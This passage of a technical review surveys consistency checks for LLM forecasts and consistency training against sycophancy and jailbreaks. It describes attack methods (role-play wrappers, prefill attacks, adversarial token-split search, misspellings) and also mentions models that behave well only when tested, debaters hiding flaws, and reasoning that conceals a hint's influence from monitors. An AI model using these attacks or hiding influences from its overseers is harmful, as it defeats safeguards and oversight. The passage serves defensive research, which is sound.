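If the model gives 0.6 to both the event and its negation, p is 0.5 and V is −2 log(2√0.24), or about 0.041. The trader loses on one question and gains more on the other:

| Outcome | Event, 0.6 → 0.5 | Negation, 0.6 → 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −0.182 | +0.223 | +0.041 |
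| It doesn't happen | +0.223 | −0.182 | +0.041 |

Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a violation. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, which should add up to 1, give about that much. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. The total for forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057, nearly six times as high.

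The formula for Cond has the same form, with p(A) × p(B given A) and p(A and B) in place of the forecasts for two wordings of one question. If the product is 0.3 and p(A and B) is 0.4, the guaranteed profit is 0.011, just over the threshold. For most of the other checks, the researchers calculate the profit numerically.

Their second measure allows for noise. It imagines a forecaster that simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster would be slightly inconsistent by chance, so the measure divides the size of a contradiction by the spread one would expect. For negation it is

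|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. The threshold is 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster that runs 400 simulations. A model that gives 0.6 to both sides scores 0.29, more than twice the threshold.

### Consistency as a sign of accuracy

If consistent forecasters are also accurate, a developer could compare models today on questions about 2028. Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency tracks accuracy in eight language models from 2024, running most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly the arbitrage measure correlated with the Brier score across forecasters.

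| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlations for all ten checks together were higher with the statistical measure, at 0.85 and 0.66. The checks on conditional probabilities were the most informative. Negation, the check that CCS relies on, was not a reliable indicator.

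With at most 15 forecasters, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.5 to differ clearly from zero. Picking the best of ten checks afterwards also inflates the correlation. Better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the researchers correlated the Brier score with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and got 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore seems to predict forecasting accuracy somewhat better than general ability does.

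Later evidence is more convincing because it compares answers within each model, rather than strong models with weak ones. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, the same rule ExpEvidence uses. In every model, answers with large contradictions tended to be inaccurate.

Contradictions are becoming smaller. In 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks, whereas two of the seven models in *Latent Coherence* were consistent to within about two percentage points on average. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater consistency.

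### Removing the arbitrage

The arbitrage calculation also produces a consistent set of forecasts, namely the prices that the trader moves the market to. Paleka and colleagues used these to build ArbitrageForecaster, which adjusts another model's answers:

1. It writes the related questions that a check requires, such as the negation.
2. It asks the original model for a forecast on each.
3. It calculates the trader's prices and returns the one for the original question.

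The adjusted forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a question a probability of 0.5, its rewording 0.6, and a rewording of the rewording 0.7. The adjusted forecast for the original question is about 0.55, but the adjusted forecast for the first rewording is about 0.65, because the procedure compares it with the next rewording and not with the original. Applying the procedure to its own output several times reduces the gap.

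The researchers tried this on GPT-4o mini with the news questions. The violation columns give the average guaranteed profit.

| Adjusted for | Violations of that check | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
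| ExpEvidence, four times | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment reduced violations of the check it targeted. But removing contradictions between questions and their negations made the forecasts less consistent overall and less accurate. Violations of Cond doubled, and violations of And rose almost sixfold. Adjusting for ExpEvidence cut violations across all ten checks by more than 40%, but improved accuracy only slightly. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on checks it wasn't adjusted for. The small gain from Paraphrase may just be the usual benefit of averaging several forecasts, since the adjustment averages the forecasts for two rewordings on a log-odds scale.

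Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together. The rate of strong contradictions fell from 10.9% to 2.9% in the negation test but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% in the rewording test. The rewording test had 104 questions, so the rise was from 13 failures to 18, which could be chance.

Cost is another obstacle. Adjusting for all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies the number of calls by 49. The researchers estimate that with GPT-4o mini, one round costs about two cents per question and four rounds cost about $2,500 per question. This is why they tested so few combinations.

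### Why accuracy can fall

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older theorem to show that moving inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent ones improves the total Brier score over all the questions involved, however the questions resolve. Paleka and colleagues scored only the original questions, so the drop in accuracy does not contradict this result.

Suppose a model gives an event 0.2 and its negation 0.5, and the event doesn't happen. The nearest consistent forecasts are 0.35 and 0.65.

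| | Squared error on the event | Squared error on the negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| After | 0.1225 | 0.1225 | 0.245 |

The total improves, but the forecast the user asked for gets worse because the adjustment mixes a good answer with a bad one. This would happen often if models handle negated questions less well than the originals, and it may explain the result for negation. The calculation uses only the probabilities, so it cannot account for which forecast was better supported.

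### Training on the checks

Paleka and colleagues suggested training a model to reduce its violations, but didn't try it. Later work has approached this in several ways.

One option is to train a model for accuracy and test whether its forecasts also become more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to forecast. Its violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks fell by 15% on the arbitrage measure and by 4% on the statistical measure. Results improved by 75% on the "And" check and by 67% on the "Consequence" check, but got worse on the "Negation" check.

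Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained for both goals at once. In their system, GPT-5.1, which can search the news, first forecasts each question. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a negation of the question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of increasingly general events. For example, winning by at least 1% can't be less likely than winning by at least 5%. GPT-5.1 forecasts all of these too. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads every forecast in the group and the reasoning behind it, and produces new probabilities.

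The researchers fine-tuned the smaller model to reduce three roughly equal penalties: the Brier score on the original questions, the size of any contradictions, and the distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 questions published after the model's release.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations (alternatives and negations) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | −9.3% | −86% |
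| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without fine-tuning | +4.0% | −100% |

Two of these methods removed every contradiction, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The fine-tuned model was the most accurate, although it left some contradictions. Without access to the reasoning behind the forecasts, the improvement in the Brier score shrank to 2.7%. This fits the explanation above, since the reasoning can show which of two conflicting forecasts has better evidence.

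Averaging ten runs alone achieved about two-thirds of the gain in accuracy, so the method's extra benefit is modest. The method also uses labels, because its Brier penalty depends on real outcomes. Such labels are easier to get in forecasting than in most tasks that people can't judge, because the outcomes eventually become known.

### Contradictions that small checks miss

All these checks cover a few questions at a time, so a set of forecasts can pass every one of them and still be impossible as a whole. Suppose a model gives each of three senators a 50% chance of voting yes, and each pair of senators a 90% chance of voting on opposite sides. The forecasts for any one pair are consistent. But with three people and two options, at least two must vote the same way, so at most two of the three pairs can disagree. An arbitrageur could sell three one-dollar bets on disagreement, one for each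 pair, at 90 cents each, collect $2.70 and pay out at most $2.

Larger checks would catch this example but miss longer ones. Suppose 101 senators sit in a ring, and a forecaster is certain that every neighbouring pair will vote differently. Any 100 of those forecasts are consistent, but all 101 together are impossible, because votes can't alternate around a ring with an odd number of seats. For a check of any fixed size, a large enough ring with an odd number of seats gives a contradiction that the check would miss.

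Forecasts can be consistent within every small set and still contradict each other as a whole. AISI raises the open question of whether consistency on every set of some fixed size would be enough in practice. Models might rarely produce contradictions that appear only in larger sets, or these might become the main kind once training has removed the simpler ones.

Checking forecasts for every possible contradiction isn't feasible. Dragonevskiy ranks traders by how many linked statements they can bet on at once. For any fixed limit, checking whether such traders can profit is computationally manageable. With no limit, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Dragonevskiy concludes that any real system can be coherent only up to some level of this ranking.

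For a modest set of forecasts, though, one can calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the whole set. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) did this for stock-market forecasts. It found that contradictions were common and often large, and that they were worse where the forecasts had richer logical links, even for models that were fairly coherent on simpler tasks. A low contradiction score on simple checks may therefore be a poor predictor of results on harder ones. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training with a continuous penalty of this kind instead of a list of separate checks.

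None of this identifies which questions belong in the set. A forecast about interest rates has implications for house prices, elections and the exchange rate, and no list of variants would cover all the related questions. Yuan and colleagues also need someone to supply the related questions for their method, and they suggest training a separate model to find them.

### Adversaries that look for contradictions

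If contradictions are rare, random testing will miss most of them. In their chess experiments, Fluri and colleagues replaced random search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that cause the largest contradictions. With a stronger version of Leela, random search found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of positions, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.08% to 0.2%. Random search found more of the small differences, so the genetic algorithm's advantage was in finding severe failures.

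A model's internals can also guide the search for contradictions. Fluri and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its decision, but rewording the fact that its attention weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" decisions.

For training, Paleka and colleagues propose an adversary designed to write checks that the forecaster will fail, because a forecaster can overfit a fixed list, for instance by answering 50% to everything. They also mention drawing a few checks at random for each question, which takes less computation. AISI also suggests active learning, in which a system selects the examples predicted to improve it most.

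Dragonevskiy trained small language models against an adversary. Before training, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were fairly coherent within one question format, but a trader could still guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by betting across formats or on negations. Training against an exactly calculated adversary reduced the profit available from negation about a hundredfold, but half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term, which ties the model's probabilities to answers that can be checked, prevented the collapse without reducing task accuracy.

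Dragonevskiy then replaced the exact adversary with a small network that learned to find profitable bets. This worked and transferred partially to the 7-billion-parameter model. A comparison without the adversary showed that the calibration term alone reduced the profit from negation by a factor of about 2.4, and that the improvement across formats came from the adversary.

The largest model's measured contradictions were close to zero, but this is less encouraging than it looks. The model was almost completely confident on most items, and a model that answers 0 or 1 to everything can easily satisfy the negation rule. The largest model also made false statements as often as before.

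The learned trader still bet on statements whose logical relations the experimenter had supplied. Finding such relations in open-ended text is harder. One proposal is cross-examination, in which an examiner asks follow-up questions until the answers conflict. Fluri and colleagues mention early experiments with this, all on questions with known answers. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, which gives one a reason to expose the other's contradictions. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers have struggled to show benefits from debates longer than two turns. It also warns that a debater might be able to find the flaw in an argument but choose not to, which would be a serious problem if the debater were a copy of the model it was meant to expose.

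### The case for a general training objective

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that self-consistency should become a standard training objective. Ordinary training scores each response separately, but many failures are visible only when one compares responses. A reply that agrees with a user may look fine until another user with the opposite opinion gets the opposite reply. They propose maximising

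L(θ) + λ·E[φ]

where L is an ordinary training objective for a model with weights θ. φ is 0 if a group of responses is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. In this framework, rewording, negation and sycophancy differ only in how one defines φ.

Dragonevskiy argues on theoretical grounds that further ordinary training wouldn't be enough to remove these contradictions. In the example, half of a corpus comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and each has a recognisable style. A perfect text predictor should give the claim a higher probability when the question is in the first author's style. If the styles identify the author 60% of the time, the predictor will give a probability of 0.6 in one style and 0.4 in the other, and a trader can guarantee a profit of 0.2 by buying at 0.4 and selling at 0.6. More data won't change this,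 because the inconsistent answers are the correct predictions of the text.

The forecasting results support part of Pres and colleagues' proposal. They warn that consistency training can settle on useless answers, such as ones too cautious to contradict anything, so they recommend combining it with an ordinary objective. Half of Dragonevskiy's runs collapsed without a calibration term, and Yuan and colleagues' successful method included real outcomes. Both methods needed some answers from outside the model, which also weakens the case for consistency as a substitute for labels.

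Pres and colleagues also hope that training on some kinds of consistency will carry over to others, much as instruction training teaches a model to follow instructions it hasn't seen before. The adjusted forecasts are evidence against this, because fixing negation made several other checks worse, but that procedure never changed the model's weights. When Dragonevskiy trained the weights, consistency improved more than the theory had predicted on a more complex pattern that wasn't used in training. Those experiments used small models and logical relations known in advance.

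A common objection is that the approach only moves the difficulty from labelling answers to choosing φ and finding related questions. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two responses agree is usually easier than writing consistent ones, so current models could judge agreement and propose the related inputs. This is plausible for a question and its negation, but much less clear for the ring of senators, where no small group of answers looks inconsistent.

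Pres and colleagues also caution that strong pressure to be consistent across many situations might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it and behave well only then. On balance, they still expect consistent models to be easier to oversee, since a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately might report that it intended to deceive.

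## Training a model to ignore misleading or hostile prompt text

Sycophancy is one of the easier kinds of inconsistency to train against, because the developer can create the related question by adding a sentence to the prompt. Suppose the clean prompt is "Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury". The wrapped prompt puts "I'm fairly sure it's A, but what do you think?" in front of the same question. The user's guess doesn't affect the correct answer, so the model should answer B to both prompts.

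In a jailbreak, the clean prompt is a harmful request that the model refuses, and the wrapper might be a role-play scenario. If the model already responds well to the clean prompt, that response can serve as the training target for the wrapped prompt.

### Copying the clean response

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024 to make a model's reasoning less sensitive to such hints. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, also applied it to jailbreaks. The procedure is short:

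1. Before training, the current model responds to each clean prompt. This response, y, stays fixed from then on.
2. The developer pairs y with the wrapped prompt.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write y when it sees the wrapped prompt.

The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning:

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of y)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to each token of y. If y is just "B" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3 after the user's hint, the loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.11.

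A developer could instead use target responses from experts or an older model, but these become outdated. The developer's guidelines may have changed since the responses were written, and copying a weaker model can make a stronger one worse. When Irpan and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. With BCT, its accuracy was 89.1%.

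Fresh targets mattered less for jailbreaks. Training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the previous generation, protected the model less than BCT did but left it answering more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the older model may not have been outdated enough for its responses to do damage.

### Copying the clean activations

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to the model's internal activations. They first tested the idea without training. While Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, read a wrapped question, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean question. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally and 65% when they overwrote only a single layer.

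ACT trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. The loss is

L = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

over all layers and matched tokens. The clean activations h₀ come from the model as it was before training and stay fixed, so only h can change.

The matched tokens are the longest identical stretch at the end of the two prompts. In the planet example, this is the whole question, because the hint comes first. The question's activations differ between the two prompts because each token's activations depend on everything before it. If the hint came after the question, only the markers that end the user's turn would match. Irpan and colleagues tried matching activations at every position, but the model's behaviour went wrong.

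ACT doesn't train on responses, so it has no target responses that could become outdated. However, it requires access to the model's activations, while BCT requires only sampling from the model and fine-tuning it.

### Results on five models

Each cell below lists the percentage before training, after ACT and after BCT. The first column of results shows how often the model avoided a wrong answer the user suggested. The jailbreak figures are for ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests. The last column covers harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks.

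| Model | Wrong suggestion avoided | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 | 95.2 / 93.3 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 | 98.1 / 100 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 97.1 / 100 / 89.4 |
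| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1 |

The two methods did about equally well against sycophancy, and MMLU accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value for every model. BCT was far stronger against jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. There were only 105 of these requests, and ordinary users rarely send ones like them. Irpan and colleagues report that milder BCT settings caused fewer wrongful refusals, and they expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help.

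Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), pushes the model towards its response to the clean prompt and away from its current response to the wrapped prompt. On Gemini, DPO stopped about as many jailbreaks as BCT, but the model answered only 63.8% of the harmless requests and became more sycophantic than before training.

It is not fully clear why BCT beat ACT on jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches the model to be cautious about classing prompts as unsafe, so it seldom flags a harmless request but misses many jailbreaks. The matching rule probably contributes too, because some jailbreaks add text at the end of the prompt, which leaves ACT with very few tokens to match. BCT doesn't have this problem because it trains the model to produce the refusal itself.

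The methods seem to change the model in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT reduced sycophancy but moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. Using both methods on Gemini brought no benefit. The average jailbreak success rate was 6.6%, compared with 5.7% for BCT alone.

### The labels hidden in the prompt pairs

Neither loss uses human labels, but both methods depend on the clean response being good. For the jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when clean and answered when wrapped, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. Although a program can detect a refusal, a person had to decide that refusing was right. The researchers acknowledge that without this filter, training could make a model consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani tested consistency training on 108 models deliberately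 given faults, with mixed results.

The sycophancy data depends on labels because the hint always suggests a wrong answer, so whoever writes it has to know which answers are wrong. A developer without an answer key could suggest any option that differs from the model's clean answer. But some of those suggestions would be correct, and in those cases training would teach the model to keep its wrong answer.

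Real users are often right, so it matters whether a trained model can still benefit from a good hint. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods, including BCT and ACT. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Making BCT's targets depend on whether the hint was correct mostly just weakened the training.

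They also found that the effect was usually large for hints placed before the answer options, as in the training data, and much smaller for hints placed after them. The models had apparently learned to discount a certain kind of hint, mainly when it appeared in the same position as in training. This is useful if such hints are usually misleading, but it is a much narrower skill than judging when a user is worth listening to.

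### Matching attention and MLP states

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a consistency method for each part. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how strongly each token attends to the others in the clean and wrapped prompts. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the MLP's internal states and measures their difference as one minus their cosine similarity, which is zero when the states point in the same direction.

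Sycophancy here is the rate at which the model gives the suggested answer with the hint, minus the rate without it. Relative sycophancy is this difference after training divided by the difference before training, so 1 means no change and 0 means the hint no longer has any effect. Averaged over five open models, relative sycophancy on unseen questions was 0.019 for AttCT, 0.04 for ACT, 0.19 for MLPCT and 0.78 for BCT.

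The gap between ACT and BCT is surprising, since Irpan and colleagues had found them equally good. BCT's earlier success on jailbreaks also did not replicate. On ClearHarm, attacks succeeded 35% of the time on average before training and 36% after BCT. Gautam and colleagues trained small add-on matrices called LoRA adapters, and had only 65 to 175 usable harmful requests per model. Irpan and colleagues changed the attention weights directly and chose the best of several learning rates for each method. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but neither team tested them.

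The effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. AttCT cut the jailbreak rate on Gemma 3 4B from 51% to 23%, but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training. On a separate sycophancy test from Anthropic, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, the average rate fell only from 90% to between 78% and 84%, depending on the method.

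### Faults that unfold over a whole response

Gautam and colleagues then applied the methods to four problems other than sycophancy and ordinary jailbreaks. One was the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's response, in a tone of agreement, and the model continues from there. A language model reads from left to right, so its activations for the prompt are the same whether or not the attacker's words follow. The loss for ACT, AttCT and MLPCT is therefore zero before training begins, and these methods have nothing to train on.

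BCT compares the model's predictions at the attacker's words and after them, where the attack has its effect. It eliminated the extra compliance that the attack produced, which had been 52% on Llama 3.1 8B and 36% on Gemma 3 27B. However, for this attack the researchers also trained the model on some refusals from an outside dataset, so consistency training may not account for all of the reduction.

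In another test, the user rejects every answer for 20 turns without giving a reason. Before consistency training, Gemma 3 27B's responses increasingly read as distressed, and by the last turn a judging model rated 62% of its responses to everyday requests as highly distressed. BCT reduced this to zero, but the three methods that match internal states raised it to between 85% and 90%.

Gautam and colleagues attribute this to the length of the conversation. The clean prompt contains only the original question, so most of the wrapped conversation has no clean counterpart whose activations the model could copy. Many internal states would satisfy the loss, and they need not produce a calm response. BCT avoids this problem by training the model to give the calm response itself, whatever internal states produce it. Matching internal states suits a short wrapper around an otherwise identical question,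 where the states to copy are well defined.

The third problem is that a model given enough harmless biographical facts about a notorious person, such as a birthplace and a favourite food, may start to answer as that person. With 32 facts, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters took on the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time. BCT trained only on facts about Hitler reduced this rate to zero for all 44 people and characters tested. MLPCT did the same, but it also lowered the model's average safety score for harmless figures such as Marie Curie from 90 to 60 out of 100. BCT's perfect score may be partly due to memorization, because its training questions included the four used in the test.

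In the remaining test, BCT almost eliminated misbehaviour that earlier training had tied to a particular instruction in the prompt.

### Transfer from one threat to another

If training teaches a model to resist pressure in general, it should help against threats that weren't in the training data. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B. The frustration score runs from 0 to 10, and the prefill column gives the extra compliance caused by the attack.

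| Trained on | Relative sycophancy | ClearHarm rate | Frustration | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, with BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Jailbreak training cut sycophancy by more than half and frustration by more than four-fifths, but it left the jailbreak rate essentially unchanged. The researchers suggest that some threats share a structure, in which confident but misleading text pushes the model towards the wrong behaviour. That doesn't explain why jailbreak training failed to reduce jailbreaks.

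Some of the transfer may come from fine-tuning of any kind. In the frustration experiments, the frustration score on maths puzzles also fell, from 4.50 to 3.20, for a comparison model trained on ordinary instructions with no consistency objective. The transfer table has no such comparison, so we can't tell from it how much of each change is due to the consistency objective.

It is also unclear whether the 0.87 in the last row is good or bad. The paper's main text treats the ClearHarm column as the success rate of attacks, which would mean that frustration training made the model much easier to jailbreak. In a forum post, Gautam, Shah and colleagues give the same account and explain that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. But an appendix gives the same two figures, 0.49 and 0.87, as the share of harmful requests that the model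 refused, and describes the change as a large improvement. The starting figure doesn't show which reading is right, because under either one the untrained model gave in about half the time.

### What changes inside the model

Gautam and colleagues measured how each training method shifted the activations of Gemma 3 4B on 300 questions that included a wrong suggestion. ACT, AttCT and MLPCT shifted them in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.79 in the middle layers. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs in those layers and partly opposite in a later one.

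The shared change was also quite concentrated. On questions where the original model followed the wrong suggestion and the trained models didn't, copying a single activation vector from the ACT-trained model into the original corrected 78% of the answers.

BCT's failure on this model weakens the comparison with it. Sycophancy on MMLU questions was 0.520 before BCT and 0.524 after, so the analysis compares three successful fixes with an unsuccessful one. But Irpan and colleagues also found that BCT and ACT affect activations differently on Gemma 3 4B, in an experiment where both methods reduced sycophancy. The difference is probably real, though this analysis alone wouldn't establish it.

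### Different tokens for the same text

All these methods assume that the wrapper is irrelevant, which is debatable when it contains an opinion from someone who might know the answer. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, studied changing how a text is split into tokens while keeping every character the same. A given text is normally split the same way every time. "Unhappy" might always become "un" and "happy", for example, although "u", "nh" and "appy" spell the same word. Models can mostly understand unusual splits, but their safety training doesn't always carry over, so an attacker who controls the tokens can search for a split that gets a harmful request answered.

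Consistency training can teach the model to respond to the unusual splits as it does to the normal one. Wolf and colleagues prove that it matters whether the unusual splits are in the prompt or the response. If they are in the response, which the model learns to predict, the lowest loss it can reach rises by the entropy of the splitting process. For example, if a response has four equally likely splits, even a model that predicts every word perfectly cannot predict the split, which adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to its loss. Training on these responses would also teach the model to write in odd fragments.

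Splitting only the prompt differently doesn't change the lowest possible loss, because the split is random and unrelated to the right response. A perfect model would ignore it. The proof applies to the best model that training could reach, and it doesn't guarantee that a real model will reach that point without losing some performance.

They trained OLMo-2-7B, an open model, on a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts, with eight random splits of each. The attack then searched separately for the most effective split against each trained model.

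| Training of OLMo-2-7B | Attacks that succeeded | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Consistency, matching output probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency, matching activations at the end of the prompt | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Fine-tuning on ready-made answers and refusals | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The training also protected against misspellings. Eight random character changes raised the untrained model's rate of unsafe responses from zero to 19.5%, but the two consistency-trained models stayed at or below 1%.

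The training data had to include harmful prompts. Training on harmless prompts alone removed about three-quarters of the distance between the activations for normal and unusual splits of harmful prompts, but attacks still succeeded 31.5% of the time. A probe for refusal helps explain why. Before training, it correctly classified every harmful prompt when the split was normal, but only 32% under attack. Training on harmless prompts left that figure at 33%, while training on the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts raised it to 92% when matching outputs and 98% when matching activations. Evidently, reducing the overall distance between activations is not enough if the small part that controls refusal stays wrong.

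The trained models became more robust but lost some accuracy on general benchmarks. Fine-tuning on ready-made answers reduced accuracy more, with a drop over three times as large on a test of following instructions. This supports Irpan and colleagues' case for using the model's own responses. Among the consistency methods, matching activations protected against the widest range of attacks but reduced accuracy the most on the two smaller models that Wolf and colleagues tested.

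### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training also makes a model robust to hostile input, but it looks for the worst input it can find. In its general form, it solves

min over θ, max over δ, of loss(θ, x + δ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the input and δ for the attacker's change to it. At each step, an inner search looks for the change that does the most damage, and an outer update makes the model resist it. In latent adversarial training, which Irpan and colleagues discuss as an alternative, the search changes the model's activations instead of its prompt.

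BCT and ACT use wrappers prepared in advance instead of searching for them, which makes them simpler and less computationally intensive. They also get their target from the clean prompt, whereas adversarial training needs a definition of a bad response before it can search for one. Their drawback is narrower coverage, since prepared wrappers may not resemble what a real attacker tries. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, matching outputs across splits made two of the three models more vulnerable to a different attack, which adds a string of text to the end of the prompt.

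Wolf and colleagues borrowed a little from adversarial training by updating the model only on the two of the eight splits where its behaviour was furthest from normal. This saved computation but didn't measurably improve robustness. The strength of the splits mattered much more. Attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time with milder splits, which added far fewer tokens, and 2% of the time with the stronger ones.

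Another approach leaves the wrappers alone and changes which responses the model trains on. BCT's targets are written once, before training, so the model never gets feedback on the mistakes it actually makes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model respond to the wrapped prompt throughout training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, then scores each token of the response:

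δₜ = log π(yₜ | wrapped prompt) − log π₀(yₜ | clean prompt)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the response. In the planet example, suppose the user's hint leads the model to give "A" a probability of 0.6, while the frozen copy gives it 0.1. If the model answers "A", δ is ln 0.6 − ln 0.1 = 1.79, and training makes that answer less likely. If it answers "B", δ is ln 0.4 − ln 0.9 = −0.81, and training makes "B" more likely.

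Across three models, the method reduced the average rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced it to 11.2%. The method also largely avoided the losses in general ability that BCT sometimes caused, such as a 28-point drop on MATH-500.

Han and colleagues also tested jailbreaks with an adaptive attacker. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate 7-billion-parameter model against each defended model, rewarding it when the defended model gave harmful responses. Their method still resisted about 99% of attacks, after training on only 100 harmful requests and their jailbroken versions. This is much stronger evidence than results on a fixed list of jailbreaks, because defences that hold against known attacks often fail once the attacker can adjust. But the attacker had a limited number of attempts and was introduced only after the defence was finished. Adversarial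 training would add its successful attacks to the defended model's training examples.

The two approaches could be combined by using an attacker's latest prompts as wrappers and the model's responses to the clean prompts as targets. Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with DPO and with stale data but not with adversarial training, so it isn't clear how much robustness the search for new attacks would add for the extra compute it requires.

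### Hidden influence

In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a question about inflation includes the words "THE ANSWER IS C", but C is wrong. A model trained with BCT gives a bad economic argument for C and doesn't mention that the prompt named it, so someone reading the reasoning would not see what caused the mistake.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that BCT encourages a model to stop mentioning hints, which it could do without learning to ignore them. The training target is a response to the clean prompt, which contains no hint to mention. Training therefore penalises a response such as "the user suggests A, but Mercury is closer", even though the answer is right and the explanation is honest. If the model stops mentioning hints that still influence it, developers who monitor its written reasoning would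 find it harder to spot problems.

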